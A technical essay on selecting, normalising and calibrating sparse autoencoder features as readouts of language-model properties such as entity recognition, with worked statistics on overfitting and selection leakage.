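Ferrando and colleagues give the most complete example of a ranking procedure for this kind of readout. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 movies, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete attributes of each, such as a movie's director and release date or a city's country and population. They marked the answers by approximate string matching and labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right. They kept half of these entities for training.

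They then encoded the residual stream at the last token of each name, at every layer, and computed separation scores on the training set. The best scores rose through the early layers of the 2B model, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off.

To get one general feature, they computed its separation for each of the four entity types and kept the lowest of the four values:

$$\text{known-entity feature} = \arg\max_{l,\,j}\ \min_{t}\ s_{l,j}^{\,t}$$

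where l is the layer, j the feature and t the entity type. They selected a feature for unknown entities in the same way.

Taking the minimum score across the four entity types guards well against features that score high by chance. Suppose a null feature has a 1% chance of exceeding some separation score on each type. Gemma 2 2B has about 426,000 residual-stream features at the 16K width, so about 4,260 null features would pass on players alone. The four types use different entities, so passing by chance on players doesn't make a feature more likely to pass on cities. The probability of passing on all four is therefore 0.01⁴, and the expected number of null features that do so is about 0.004. Averaging the four scores would be a weaker guard, because a very high score on one type could make up for low scores on the other three.

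When features are ranked by their minimum score across the four entity types, one that recognises only basketball players scores close to zero on songs and drops out, even if it would be the best choice for a readout used only on players. The minimum also can't remove an artifact feature that works in all four types. For example, if unknown players, movies, cities and songs all tend to have odder names, a feature that responds to odd spellings can score well on all of them.

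Before selecting the top-ranked features, Ferrando and colleagues removed every feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. A feature that common is probably not specific to entities. This filter doesn't use the labels, so it can't overfit them.

The selected features behaved largely as hoped on individual examples. The known-entity feature of Gemma 2 2B fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-entity features fired more often and the known-entity features less often. The paper acknowledges that some of these titles may overlap with the training data, since a new song can share its name with an older one. The check also used only songs released after the cutoff, so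 it provides little evidence about how often the unknown-entity feature fires on songs the model does know.

They switched to the t-statistic to test whether the older Gemma 2B chat model was about to answer correctly. They expected correct and incorrect answers to differ in how strongly features fired, which firing frequencies would not show. They again kept the feature with the best minimum score across entity types, excluding players, and read it at the last tokens of the prompt. This feature had an AUROC of 0.73 on the test set. In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation".

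### How many features to keep

Both of those searches ended with k = 1, the easiest readout to inspect. One feature can be enough when the autoencoder has a unit for the property. Kantamneni and colleagues tested each of the top 128 features for each dataset as a classifier on its own, and the best one for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989. But if the autoencoder splits the property across several features, any one of them misses part of it.

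The usual alternative is to keep a fixed number of features, k. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 features for probes that are easy to interpret and may overfit less, and 128 for performance. In their preliminary tests, with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, a larger k gave a higher test AUROC on average. That result applies to classifiers that fit a weight to each feature and can give a useless one almost no weight. A readout that averages its features gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones, so a large k can hurt it more.

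They also tried reducing k by having a language model rank the top eight features for three tasks by how relevant their descriptions were. They then tested the readouts on altered data, such as prompts translated into French. Keeping only the most relevant feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that all eight were needed.

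Zhang and colleagues describe an automatic rule from earlier work on steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding to its activations. It sorts the features by mutual information and takes the smallest k for which

$$\frac{\sum_{u=1}^{k} I_{(u)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} I_j} \ge K$$

where I₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th largest value, M is the number of features and K is a chosen share of the total. This looks more principled than picking k, but it replaces one free choice with another. The denominator is also a problem. Estimates of mutual information are rarely exactly zero, even for null features. Suppose 20 real features have 0.3 bits each, for a total of 6, and the other 16,364 average 0.001 bits by chance. The chance total is then about 16 bits, so a cutoff of half the sum would take all 20 real features and then hundreds of null ones or more.

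A third approach is to find the point of diminishing returns. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied whether three models represent relations between words, such as antonyms. They trained a linear probe on the 32,768 features of each autoencoder and ranked the features by absolute weight. They then removed the top k features and measured how much the probe's output for the relation changed on the training data. From a fixed list, they chose the smallest k that produced at least 90% of the change seen at k = 327 (1% of the features). This k was 296 for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 and 256 for Llama 3.1 8B.

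These values are suspiciously close to the reference. If all 327 features contributed equally, reaching 90% would take 295 of them, and the next value on the list was 296. So for the two smaller models, the curve had no clear point of diminishing returns, and the rule mostly returned its upper limit. The features were better than arbitrary ones, since the same number of random features gave less than 10% of the effect. But the procedure measures how much the probe relies on its features, on the data used to train the probe. A curve of AUROC against k, measured on calibration examples not used for the ranking, would better show how many features a readout needs.

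### Redundant features

Ranking features one at a time tends to fill the list with near-duplicates, because whatever makes one of them score well does the same for the others. Adding duplicates to a readout helps much less than adding independent features. Suppose that each of k features has the same standardised difference d, and that any two of them have correlation ρ within each class. The average of the k features then has the standardised difference

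$$d_k = d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

If each feature had d = 1 and normally distributed activations, which sparse features do not have, a single feature would have an AUROC of 0.76. Combining ten independent features would raise it to 0.99, but combining ten with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 would raise it only to 0.83. Adding more features with the same correlation would never raise it above about 0.84.

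The direct evidence on redundancy comes from steering. Zhang and colleagues ranked features of Gemma 2 9B by mutual information and then steered with each one separately on 200 examples. Most had little effect, but some single features corrected more answers than steering with all of them together, and at layer 30 the most effective feature ranked fairly low. They attribute this to strong features in earlier layers also activating weaker ones downstream, which correlate with the behaviour but do little to produce it. A readout doesn't have this problem, because a feature can be a good indicator without causing anything. Counting the same signal many times would only be wasteful.

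*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four rules for ranking features for steering: mean difference, difference in firing frequency, a combination of the two, and mutual information. No rule was best on all three tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, mutual information worked best for making the model follow a supplied document, the combination for changing sentiment, and mean difference for reducing toxicity. As k, the number of features kept, increased from 100 to 1,500, the success rate rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell.

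They also tested whether the top 100 features were the best 100. They kept the first 50 and filled the other places with a random 50 from ranks 51 to 150, repeating this 32 times. Some of the random sets did better than the original. This is limited evidence, because some of 32 random sets would probably do better even if all the features in that range were equally good. Still, it suggests that the exact order after the first 50 carried little information about which features steer well.

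Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting, which can give the parts of one concept very different ranks. Their method keeps the top-ranked features and adds the features whose decoder columns are most similar to theirs. The gains were mostly modest. With mean difference on Gemma 2 2B, for example, the success rate for changing sentiment rose from 46.9% to 47.5%.

Features with similar decoder columns can both be useful in a readout, because they may fire on different tokens. For example, the separate features for capital "L" and lowercase "l" may point in similar directions, but they never fire on the same token, so a readout needs both. Two features that fire on the same forty players add little to each other, even if their decoder columns differ. The useful check for redundancy in a readout is therefore how often the selected features fire on the same calibration examples.

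A researcher can build this check into the selection by starting with the best single feature and adding, at each step, the one that most improves the combined score. This skips duplicates and finds features that cover the players the others miss. But it also compares thousands of candidates at every step, which gives null features more chances to be selected.

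## Normalising the selected features and combining them into one score

Dividing each activation by its typical size and averaging, as in the LeBron James example, works only if every selected feature fires on familiar names. Most selections also include features that fire on unfamiliar ones, and these have to lower the score. A more general version of the support score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I} s_i\,\frac{f_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

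Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i's activation over all calibration examples, both positive and negative. The sign sᵢ is +1 if the feature's average activation is higher on positive examples and −1 if higher on negative ones. The fraction is a z-score, the number of standard deviations the activation is above its calibration mean.

This formula combines common steps and is not a standard taken from one paper. *IHearYou* (2025) uses a similar formula in speech analysis to estimate indicators of depression from acoustic features. It converts each feature to a z-score, limits extreme values, flips the sign where a low value counts as evidence, and sums the results. For features where any departure from the mean counts, it can use the absolute value of the z-score instead. That option would suit some of the features that mutual information detects but a plain weighted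 sum cannot use.

Including features of both signs can help. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) trained classifiers to detect objects that a vision-language model had made up. A feature associated with made-up objects and one associated with real objects worked better together than either alone.

### Why raw activations cannot simply be added

Suppose a readout has three features, with these invented calibration constants and activations on a new name:

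| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Sign | Activation | Signed z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | + | 10 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | + | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | − | 0 | 1 |

The support score is (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67. Adding the signed raw activations instead gives 10 + 0.5 − 0 = 10.5, of which feature A contributes 95%. After normalisation, feature B is as far above its average as A is, but it has almost no effect on the raw sum. Feature C's inactivity is mild evidence of recognition, but it adds nothing to the raw sum.

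The autoencoder itself can cause part of the difference in scale. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that every decoder column it checked in Gemma Scope has length 1. In Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, the lengths range from 0.87 to 2.14, so an activation of 1 on one feature can add as much to the reconstructed vector as an activation of about 2.5 on another. Dividing by σ removes this difference, because a feature's standard deviation has the same units as its activations.

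Multiplying out the formula shows what each constant does:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i \in I} \frac{s_i}{k\,\sigma_i}\,f_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I}\frac{s_i\,\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The second sum is the same for every example, so subtracting the means doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUROC. It only sets the average calibration score to zero. A badly estimated mean shifts every score equally, which a new threshold can correct. The standard deviations matter more because they determine the weights, so a bad estimate gives one feature too much or too little influence.

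### The rare-feature problem

Suppose we add a fourth feature, counted as evidence of recognition, that fired on 2 of the 100 calibration names with an activation of 10 each time. Its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 1.4. If it fires at 10 on a new name, its z-score is (10 − 0.2)/1.4 = 7.

The score in the example is 1.21 when the rare feature does not fire and (2 + 2 + 1 + 7)/4 = 3 when it does. Even a name on which A, B and C are exactly average would score 7/4 = 1.75 if the rare feature fired, so it would outrank a name on which all three pointed to recognition but the rare feature did not fire.

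The size of the activation has nothing to do with this. If a feature fires on a share p of the examples, always with activation a, its mean is pa and its standard deviation is a√(p(1 − p)). Its z-score when it fires is then

$$z = \frac{a - pa}{a\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The activation cancels, so the z-score depends only on how rare the feature is. It is 1 for a feature that fires on half the names and about 10 for one that fires on 1% of them.

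Two firings are too little evidence to justify a large weight. With 50 known and 50 unknown names, a null feature that fires twice has about a 25% chance of firing only on known ones. Its separation would be at most 0.04, so it would seldom rank in the top ten by that measure, but a readout that keeps a hundred features could easily include several like it.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table compares two features whose activation is always 10 when they fire. One fires on 2% of the calibration names and the other on half of them. Each entry is the feature's normalised value when it fires.

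| Normalisation | Fires on 2% | Fires on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| z-score | 7 | 1 |
| z-score clipped at 3 | 3 | 1 |
| log(1 + activation), then z-score | 7 | 1 |
| Divided by root mean square | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Divided by maximum | 1 | 1 |
| On or off | 1 | 1 |

Clipping replaces any z-score above a limit, such as 3, with that limit, and any z-score below −3 with −3. In the four-feature example, it lowers the score from 3 to 2. The rare feature still contributes more to the score than any other, and the limit is one more constant to choose. Clipping also discards real differences in strength above the limit.

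Taking log(1 + activation) helps when a feature's activations vary widely. If a feature usually fires at 10 and occasionally at 500, the logarithms are about 2.4 and 6.2. But a feature that always fires at the same strength still has only two values after the transformation, zero and one other, so its z-score is still 7. The logarithm also treats features unequally, compressing an activation of 10 heavily and one of 0.5 hardly at all.

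Dividing by the maximum keeps zeros at zero and puts the rare feature on the same scale as the others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, which is equivalent when the feature's minimum is zero. But one outlier can set the scale. If the largest calibration activation is 500, a normal activation of 10 becomes 0.02. The average activation over the examples where the feature fires is a more stable divisor, although for a very rare feature it is also based on only a couple of numbers. Dividing by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared activation, also keeps zeros at zero but doesn't solve the rare-feature problem, because the divisor shrinks as the feature fires less often.

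Setting a minimum firing frequency removes rare features before selection. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) required at least 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, because statistics such as a feature's average strength when active are unreliable with fewer. For a support score, the minimum should count the calibration examples on which the feature fires, because a feature for recognised names can be rare in ordinary text but common in a list of names. By the formula above, a minimum of 10% of calibration examples caps the z-score at 3 for a feature that fires at constant strength.

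Percentages can mislead in a small dataset. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) ran 85 short statements through Gemma 3 4B and looked for features that distinguished coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and open conceptual questions. A candidate had to fire on at least 5% of the examples in its class, so a single example was enough for the 12 open questions. One paradox candidate fired on 9% of the 32 paradoxes and on nothing else. That is only three statements, which could all have been versions of the same paradox. Lee presents these features only as candidates.

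Floors can also remove good features. In a sentiment task, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) found that one of the ten most predictive features was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A strict floor can also shrink the pool considerably. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) kept only Gemma Scope features that activated on at least 15 texts in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened versions of those texts. Together, the two filters excluded 51% of features at the 65K width and 79% at the 1M width, and the paper warns that they may favour simpler features.

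The last option is to record only whether each feature is on. The support score is then the number of active positive-sign features minus the number of active negative-sign features, divided by k, which is easy to check by hand. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed each Gemma Scope feature over the tokens of a text, set the feature to 1 if its sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained logistic regressions on the result. These on/off features beat both a word-count baseline and a probe on the model's activations. Keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest activations per token sometimes did slightly better, but required more computation.

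Their classifiers used all the features with fitted weights, so the result may not carry over to an average of ten features. A single cutoff of 1 would also work poorly in the example above, because feature B would count as off at 0.5 even though that is two standard deviations above its mean. Like ranking by separation, on/off values ignore differences in strength.

None of these methods removes variation that many features share. Several of Lee's frequently active candidates correlated strongly with the length of the residual-stream vector, by up to 0.91 in absolute value. If a longer vector raises ten selected features at once, all ten z-scores rise, and so does their average. A simple check is to correlate the finished score with the vector's length on the calibration examples.

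### Equal weights or fitted weights

Averaging z-scores gives every selected feature the same weight. The alternative is to learn the weights by fitting a logistic regression, usually with an L1 penalty. *HalluSAE* (2026) does this to detect hallucinations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) does it to detect AI-written text, using Gemma Scope features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B.

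The main advantage of fitted weights is that they take correlations into account. Take two features with standardised differences d₁ and d₂ and correlation ρ within each class. If the activations are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the best weights on the z-scores are proportional to

$$w_1 \propto d_1 - \rho\,d_2, \qquad w_2 \propto d_2 - \rho\,d_1$$

With d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the second weight is zero, because the second feature adds no information beyond the first. Weighting the two equally would lower the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.73. If ρ were 0.8, the second weight would be negative, even though the feature is more active on known names, because subtracting it would remove noise that it shares with the first feature.

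Negative weights of this kind make a readout harder to explain. Dugan and colleagues explain a prediction by listing the features that contributed most to it, with their descriptions. In such a list, a "known player" feature would appear as evidence against recognition. With equal weights, each feature contributes sᵢzᵢ/k, always in the direction its sign indicates.

Fitted weights can also overfit more easily than equal weights, because a regression uses the labels to set a real number for each selected feature rather than just a sign. With 100 features and 50 names whose activation vectors are linearly independent, a regression can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. A penalty limits this, but you have to choose its strength. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* tuned both the penalty strength and the number of features, and saw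 no difference in performance between L1 and L2, a penalty on squared weights that shrinks them without setting them to zero.

When one class is scarce, there may be too few examples to tune anything. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with as few as one to ten positive examples and fixed the penalty in advance, because setting some aside for validation would have left too few for training. In this range, adding many negative examples raised the AUROC of their five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on honesty detection, compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was close to zero.

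None of these studies compares equal and fitted weights on the same small set of selected features. With a few dozen labelled names, equal weights seem the safer default, provided the researcher has removed near-duplicates. With many hundreds of names, a regression can estimate weights for ten or twenty features reasonably well.

### From a score to a threshold or a probability

A support score of zero means that a name looks like the average calibration example, which is not necessarily the boundary between known and unknown names. If 80% of the calibration names are known, the average known name scores only slightly above zero, and many known names score below zero.

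To turn the score into a yes or no, the researcher picks a threshold on calibration data, such as the one that gives the best F1 or the one that wrongly accepts 5% of unknown names. If the calibration data has only 50 unknown names, 5% is two or three names, so the second threshold depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring unknown names.

Platt scaling turns the score into a probability with a logistic curve:

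$$P(\text{known}\mid S) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(aS+b)}}$$

The two constants a and b come from a logistic regression of the labels on the score. With a = 2 and b = −1, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 50% and a score of 1.67 to 91%. Fitting two constants takes relatively little data, but the curve fits badly if the true relationship between score and probability has another shape.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and starts with their labels as the estimates. Wherever a lower-scoring group has a higher average than the next one, it merges the two and gives both the combined average. For six examples with labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of increasing score, the final estimates are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method assigns a probability of 100% here based on only two examples, which shows how easily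 it overfits.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a linear probe. The probe was trained to predict which questions, such as who holds an office, a model can answer correctly when given a date but otherwise tends to answer with outdated information. Hossain and colleagues fitted the probe on one part of the data, the isotonic curve on a second and the thresholds on a third, and kept a fourth for testing. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the second part had 863 records but only 19 positives. They call that isotonic fit "high-variance" and report its probabilities only descriptively. For example, if ten records near the top of the score range included two of the positives, the curve there would be at 20%, and a third positive among those ten would raise it to 30%.

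Thresholds also generalised poorly. For the same model, the threshold with the best F1 on the validation data detected none of the 32 conflicts in the test data.

Good calibration can hide a readout that doesn't work. Two measures are common, and Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, define both. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and actual rates. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes; in the two-class case, with yᵢ equal to 1 or 0, it is

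$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Hossain and colleagues' detectors had calibration errors below 0.02 on the test data, and the one for Qwen-2.5-1.5B had a Brier score of 0.024. These low scores don't show that the detector could identify conflicts, because only 32 of the 1,337 test records were conflicts. Giving every record the same probability of 2.4% would have produced a Brier score of 0.023. The detector's AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

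Miao and colleagues note that methods such as isotonic regression adjust probabilities but cannot improve accuracy. If an unknown name has a higher support score than a known one, neither Platt scaling with a positive slope nor isotonic regression can move the known name above it.

The probabilities also depend on the share of positives in the calibration data. Suppose a readout calibrated on equal numbers of known and unknown names gives a name a 90% chance of being known, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one name in ten is known where the readout is used, and scores within each class are distributed as before, the correct odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, or 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance.

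### The constants in the finished readout

With equal weights and k = 10, the readout now contains ten feature indices, ten means, ten standard deviations and ten signs. It also depends on:

- the autoencoder, the layer and the token or pooling rule;
- k itself, and any firing-frequency floor;
- the clipping limit, or whichever transformation replaces it;
- the fitted weights and penalty strength, if a regression replaces the average;
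- the threshold, and either the two Platt constants or the steps of the isotonic curve.

All of these must come from calibration data or from decisions made before seeing any results. That includes the means and standard deviations, which are easy to compute on the whole dataset by mistake. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), a study of a speech-recognition model, shows the correct order. It divided the training data into five parts, trained on four at a time, and computed the scaling constants from those four alone. It then applied the constants unchanged to the fifth part and to the test data.

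The threshold and the probability curve should also come from calibration examples that were not used to select the features. The selected features fit the examples used to choose them better than they fit new examples, so a Platt curve fitted to the same examples would be too steep and its probabilities too extreme. With only 200 labelled names, setting some aside for calibration leaves fewer for selection. The means and standard deviations require no labels, so a researcher can estimate them from thousands of unlabelled names of the same kind, as long as none of those names is in the test data.

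## How selection overfits and how it inflates the reported result

Selecting features from labelled examples can fail in two ways. In overfitting, the selected features fit the calibration names by chance, so the readout does badly on new names. A researcher can detect this by testing the readout on names that weren't used in the selection. If the AUROC is 0.94 on the calibration data and 0.5 on the test data, the readout is useless. In selection leakage, the test names influenced the selection, so the same useless readout can still score 0.94 on both sets, and the researcher can't detect the problem from the scores.

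Leakage can also inflate the result of a readout that works, so that a paper reports an AUROC of 0.85 when the true value is 0.80. How much either failure matters depends on how well features can fit by chance, which we can calculate.

### The best of 16,384 null features

Suppose a researcher has 50 known and 50 unknown names, and all 16,384 features are null, meaning they have no relation to the label. Assume for now that their activations are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The researcher ranks the features by how much more active they are on known names than on unknown ones.

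With n names per class, the difference between a feature's two class averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} = 0.2$$

Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives a value z, which follows a standard normal distribution for every null feature. (This z describes a feature's class difference, unlike the z-scores of single activations in the support score.) If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the expected number of null features above a value t is

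$$16{,}384 \times (1-\Phi(t))$$

This equals 1 at t = 3.84. The largest z averages slightly more, just under 4. The best null feature therefore has a Cohen's d (the difference in means, measured in standard deviations) of about 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

To convert d to an AUROC, take one random known name and one random unknown name. The difference between their activations has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the known name ranks higher with probability

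$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.57) = 0.71$$

An AUROC of 0.71 might seem a promising start for a single feature, but here it is pure chance.

Combining features makes the problem worse. The ten best null features have an average z of about 3.5, or an average d of 0.70. Averaging ten independent features multiplies d by √10, which gives 2.2 and an AUROC of 0.94. In general, if z̄ is the average z of the k selected null features,

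$$\text{AUROC on the selection data} \approx \Phi\!\left(\bar z\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right)$$

With k = 100, z̄ falls to 2.8 but the AUROC exceeds 0.999. On new names, the AUROC is 0.5 for every k. A researcher who plots AUROC against k on the data she used for the ranking will therefore see a rising curve even if none of the features predicts the label.

Ranking by the absolute difference effectively doubles the number of candidates, which raises the best z to about 4.1 and the AUROC of the top ten to 0.95.

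### Dead, sparse and correlated features

Unlike these idealised features, many real features never fire on the calibration names, so they cannot be selected. In Lee's study of 85 statements, an average of 10.9 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features were active on each statement, so at most about 930 different features fired across the whole set.

The best null score grows slowly with the number of candidates, because the normal distribution thins out quickly in its tail. With 930 candidates and 50 names per class, the best null feature has a z of about 3.2 and a d of 0.64, so removing 94% of the candidates lowers the best d by only a fifth. A 1M autoencoder has 64 times as many features as a 16K one, but this raises the best null z only from 4 to 4.9.

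Sparsity limits what one feature can do by chance. Suppose each of 100 names activates 80 features, for 8,000 activations in total, and that 1,600 null features share them equally, firing on five names each. The probability that all five are known names is

$$\frac{50\cdot 49\cdot 48\cdot 47\cdot 46}{100\cdot 99\cdot 98\cdot 97\cdot 96} = 0.028$$

About 45 null features would then fire only on known names. Each has a d of 0.47, which would mean an AUROC of 0.63 if activations were normally distributed. Its actual AUROC is 0.55, because it does not fire on 90% of the known names, and those names tie with the unknown ones at zero.

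Ten of these features together are much more convincing. If they fire independently, a known name activates none of them with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and no unknown name activates any. Scoring each name by its number of active features gives an AUROC of 0.65 + 0.35/2 = 0.83. Real firing rates are far less even, so this figure only indicates the scale of the problem. A stepwise search, which prefers features that fire on different names, could raise the AUROC further.

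Correlation between features usually lowers these figures. If the ten best null features had a pairwise correlation of 0.5 within each class, their average would have a d of 0.94 instead of 2.2 and an AUROC of 0.75 instead of 0.94.

Correlation between prompts has the opposite effect. Suppose the 50 prompts in each class consist of ten names in five phrasings each, and a feature responds almost identically to all five. The effective n is then closer to 10 than to 50, and the best null d is nearer 1.8 than 0.8. Treating the 50 prompts as independent therefore greatly overstates the evidence.

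### Why the number of examples matters so much

The best z is about 4 regardless of n, so the best null d is about 4√(2/n). This shrinks as the researcher adds names, while the d of a real feature stays the same. The table below is again for 16,384 independent, normally distributed null features, plus one real feature with a true d of 0.5.

| Names per class | d of the best null feature | AUROC of the ten best null features, on the selection data | Chance that the real feature ranks in the top ten |
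|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 96% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.69 | over 99% |

With 20 names per class, about 930 null features would typically outrank the real one. No ranking rule based on the class difference can recover it, because the data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from the rest. With 500 per class, the real feature's d is twice that of the best null feature. The figure of 1.26 is slightly too low because it treats the standard deviations as known. Estimating them from the same 40 names raises it to about 1.4.

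Adding examples of just one class lowers the best null d by a limited amount. With 20 known names, the standard error cannot fall below √(1/20) however many unknown names there are, so the best null d stays above about 0.89.

In the third column, with 500 names per class, the real feature is almost certain to make the top ten, but ten null features still reach an AUROC of 0.69 on the data used to select them. The score on those thousand labelled names is therefore unreliable, even though they are enough to find the right feature.

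Selection also exaggerates real features. With 50 names per class, a feature needs an observed d of about 0.65 to make the top ten. The real feature, whose true d is 0.5, gets in only if chance raises its observed d to at least that level. It will therefore separate new names less well than its observed d suggests, even though choosing it was correct.

### How test data gets into the selection

These results are for the calibration data, and a separate test would correct them only if its names were set aside before the ranking started. Suppose the researcher ranks features on all 100 names, keeps ten null features and only then sets aside 20 random names as a test. The selected features have an average d of 0.70 over the 100 names. A random subset of those names has the same difference on average, so the AUROC on the 20 "test" names will still be about 0.94. Fitting the weights, constants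 and threshold on only the other 80 names will make almost no difference.

Ranking before splitting is the most direct route for leakage, but there are others:

- **Choosing a configuration by its test score.** This includes the layer, width, L0 and k. On 50 known and 50 unknown test names, the AUROC of a useless readout varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058. The best of 20 independent useless readouts would average 0.61. The best of the 885 configurations counted earlier for Gemma 2 2B would average 0.69, although neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real figure would be lower.
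- **Choosing a threshold on the test data.** This inflates accuracy and F1 but not the AUROC.
- **Normalising with test statistics.** Computing the means and standard deviations on all the names reveals little, because they use no labels. Computing the signs on all the names is a form of selection.
- **Sharing entities or near-duplicates across the split.** If LeBron James appears in calibration under one question and in the test under another, a feature specific to his name will work on both. The result then says little about players whom the readout has not met.
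- **Reading test examples while naming features.** A researcher who drops a feature because it fires on an unknown test name has used that name's label to select features, even if she never computed a score.

The last route is the hardest to notice afterwards. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes a similar pattern in which brain researchers alternate between preliminary plots and statistics for months and lose track of which came first.

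### The same mistake in genetics and neuroscience

Biologists met this problem when they began measuring thousands of genes in a few dozen tumour samples. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) addressed studies that built diagnostic rules from such data. Many researchers evaluated their rules by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. But they had often chosen the genes using the full dataset, so each test part had already influenced the choice.

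*Analyzing Kernel Matrices for the Identification of Differentially Expressed Genes* recounts that Ambroise and McLachlan insisted on keeping the validation samples out of gene selection. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites an experiment in which the bias from including them produced perfect classification of completely fake datasets. This agrees with the calculation above, where a hundred null features rank 100 names almost perfectly.

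*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* calls selection on the full dataset the most severe form of the problem. In a milder form, researchers rank genes on training samples only, then use the validation samples to decide which of several gene sets to keep. The equivalent for a readout is to rank features on training data only, then choose k by test AUROC. This is milder because the researcher compares perhaps a dozen values of k instead of thousands of features.

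In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called it "double dipping" to use the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They obtained spurious effects when they ran widely used analyses on noise.

MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes one of the paper's simulations, which has four experimental conditions. The researchers select a brain region where activity is higher in condition A than in condition D, then compare A with B. The simulation sets A and B to be equal, but the difference between them appears significant at p < 0.01. Selection favours places where noise happened to raise activity in A, and that noise is still present in the comparison with B. The distortion disappears when the researchers use independent data to define the region.

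The simulation matters for readouts because its second comparison was not the one used for selection. Suppose a researcher selects features by comparing famous players with invented ones, then reports that the same features also separate those famous players from obscure ones. The chance fluctuations in the famous group that helped these features get selected also inflate the second result, so it is not an independent finding.

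### What leakage costs on ordinary datasets

Calculations with null features show the worst case. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the actual effect of leakage on 2,047 classification datasets, mostly public benchmarks. For each dataset, Roth compared a correct five-fold cross-validation with a version containing one deliberate leak. All the datasets were tables, with a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 columns, so they are very different from a dataset of a hundred names and 16,384 features.

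Normalising with statistics from the full data raised the AUROC by at most about 0.005, even with 50 rows. This suggests that computing a support score's means and standard deviations in the same way would inflate the result very little. But replacing each category with its average outcome, which uses the labels, raised the AUROC by 0.021. That supports treating the signs differently from the other constants.

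Picking the best of ten models by test score gave an AUROC 0.040 higher on average than picking one of them at random, with an increase in 92% of datasets. This gap includes both leakage and a legitimate benefit of selection, since the best of ten models is often truly better than a random one. To measure leakage alone, the baseline would need to choose the best of the same ten on calibration data and then test it once.

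The experiment also gave an odd result when there was only one model to choose from. Both versions then pick at random, so the gap should be zero, but it was −0.021. Roth attributes this to the noisiness of a single test score, or to fluctuation around zero, but averaging over 2,047 datasets should cancel such noise, and the reported effect size puts the gap about 25 standard errors from zero. Some other difference between the two procedures must be responsible, and it may also affect the 0.040 figure.

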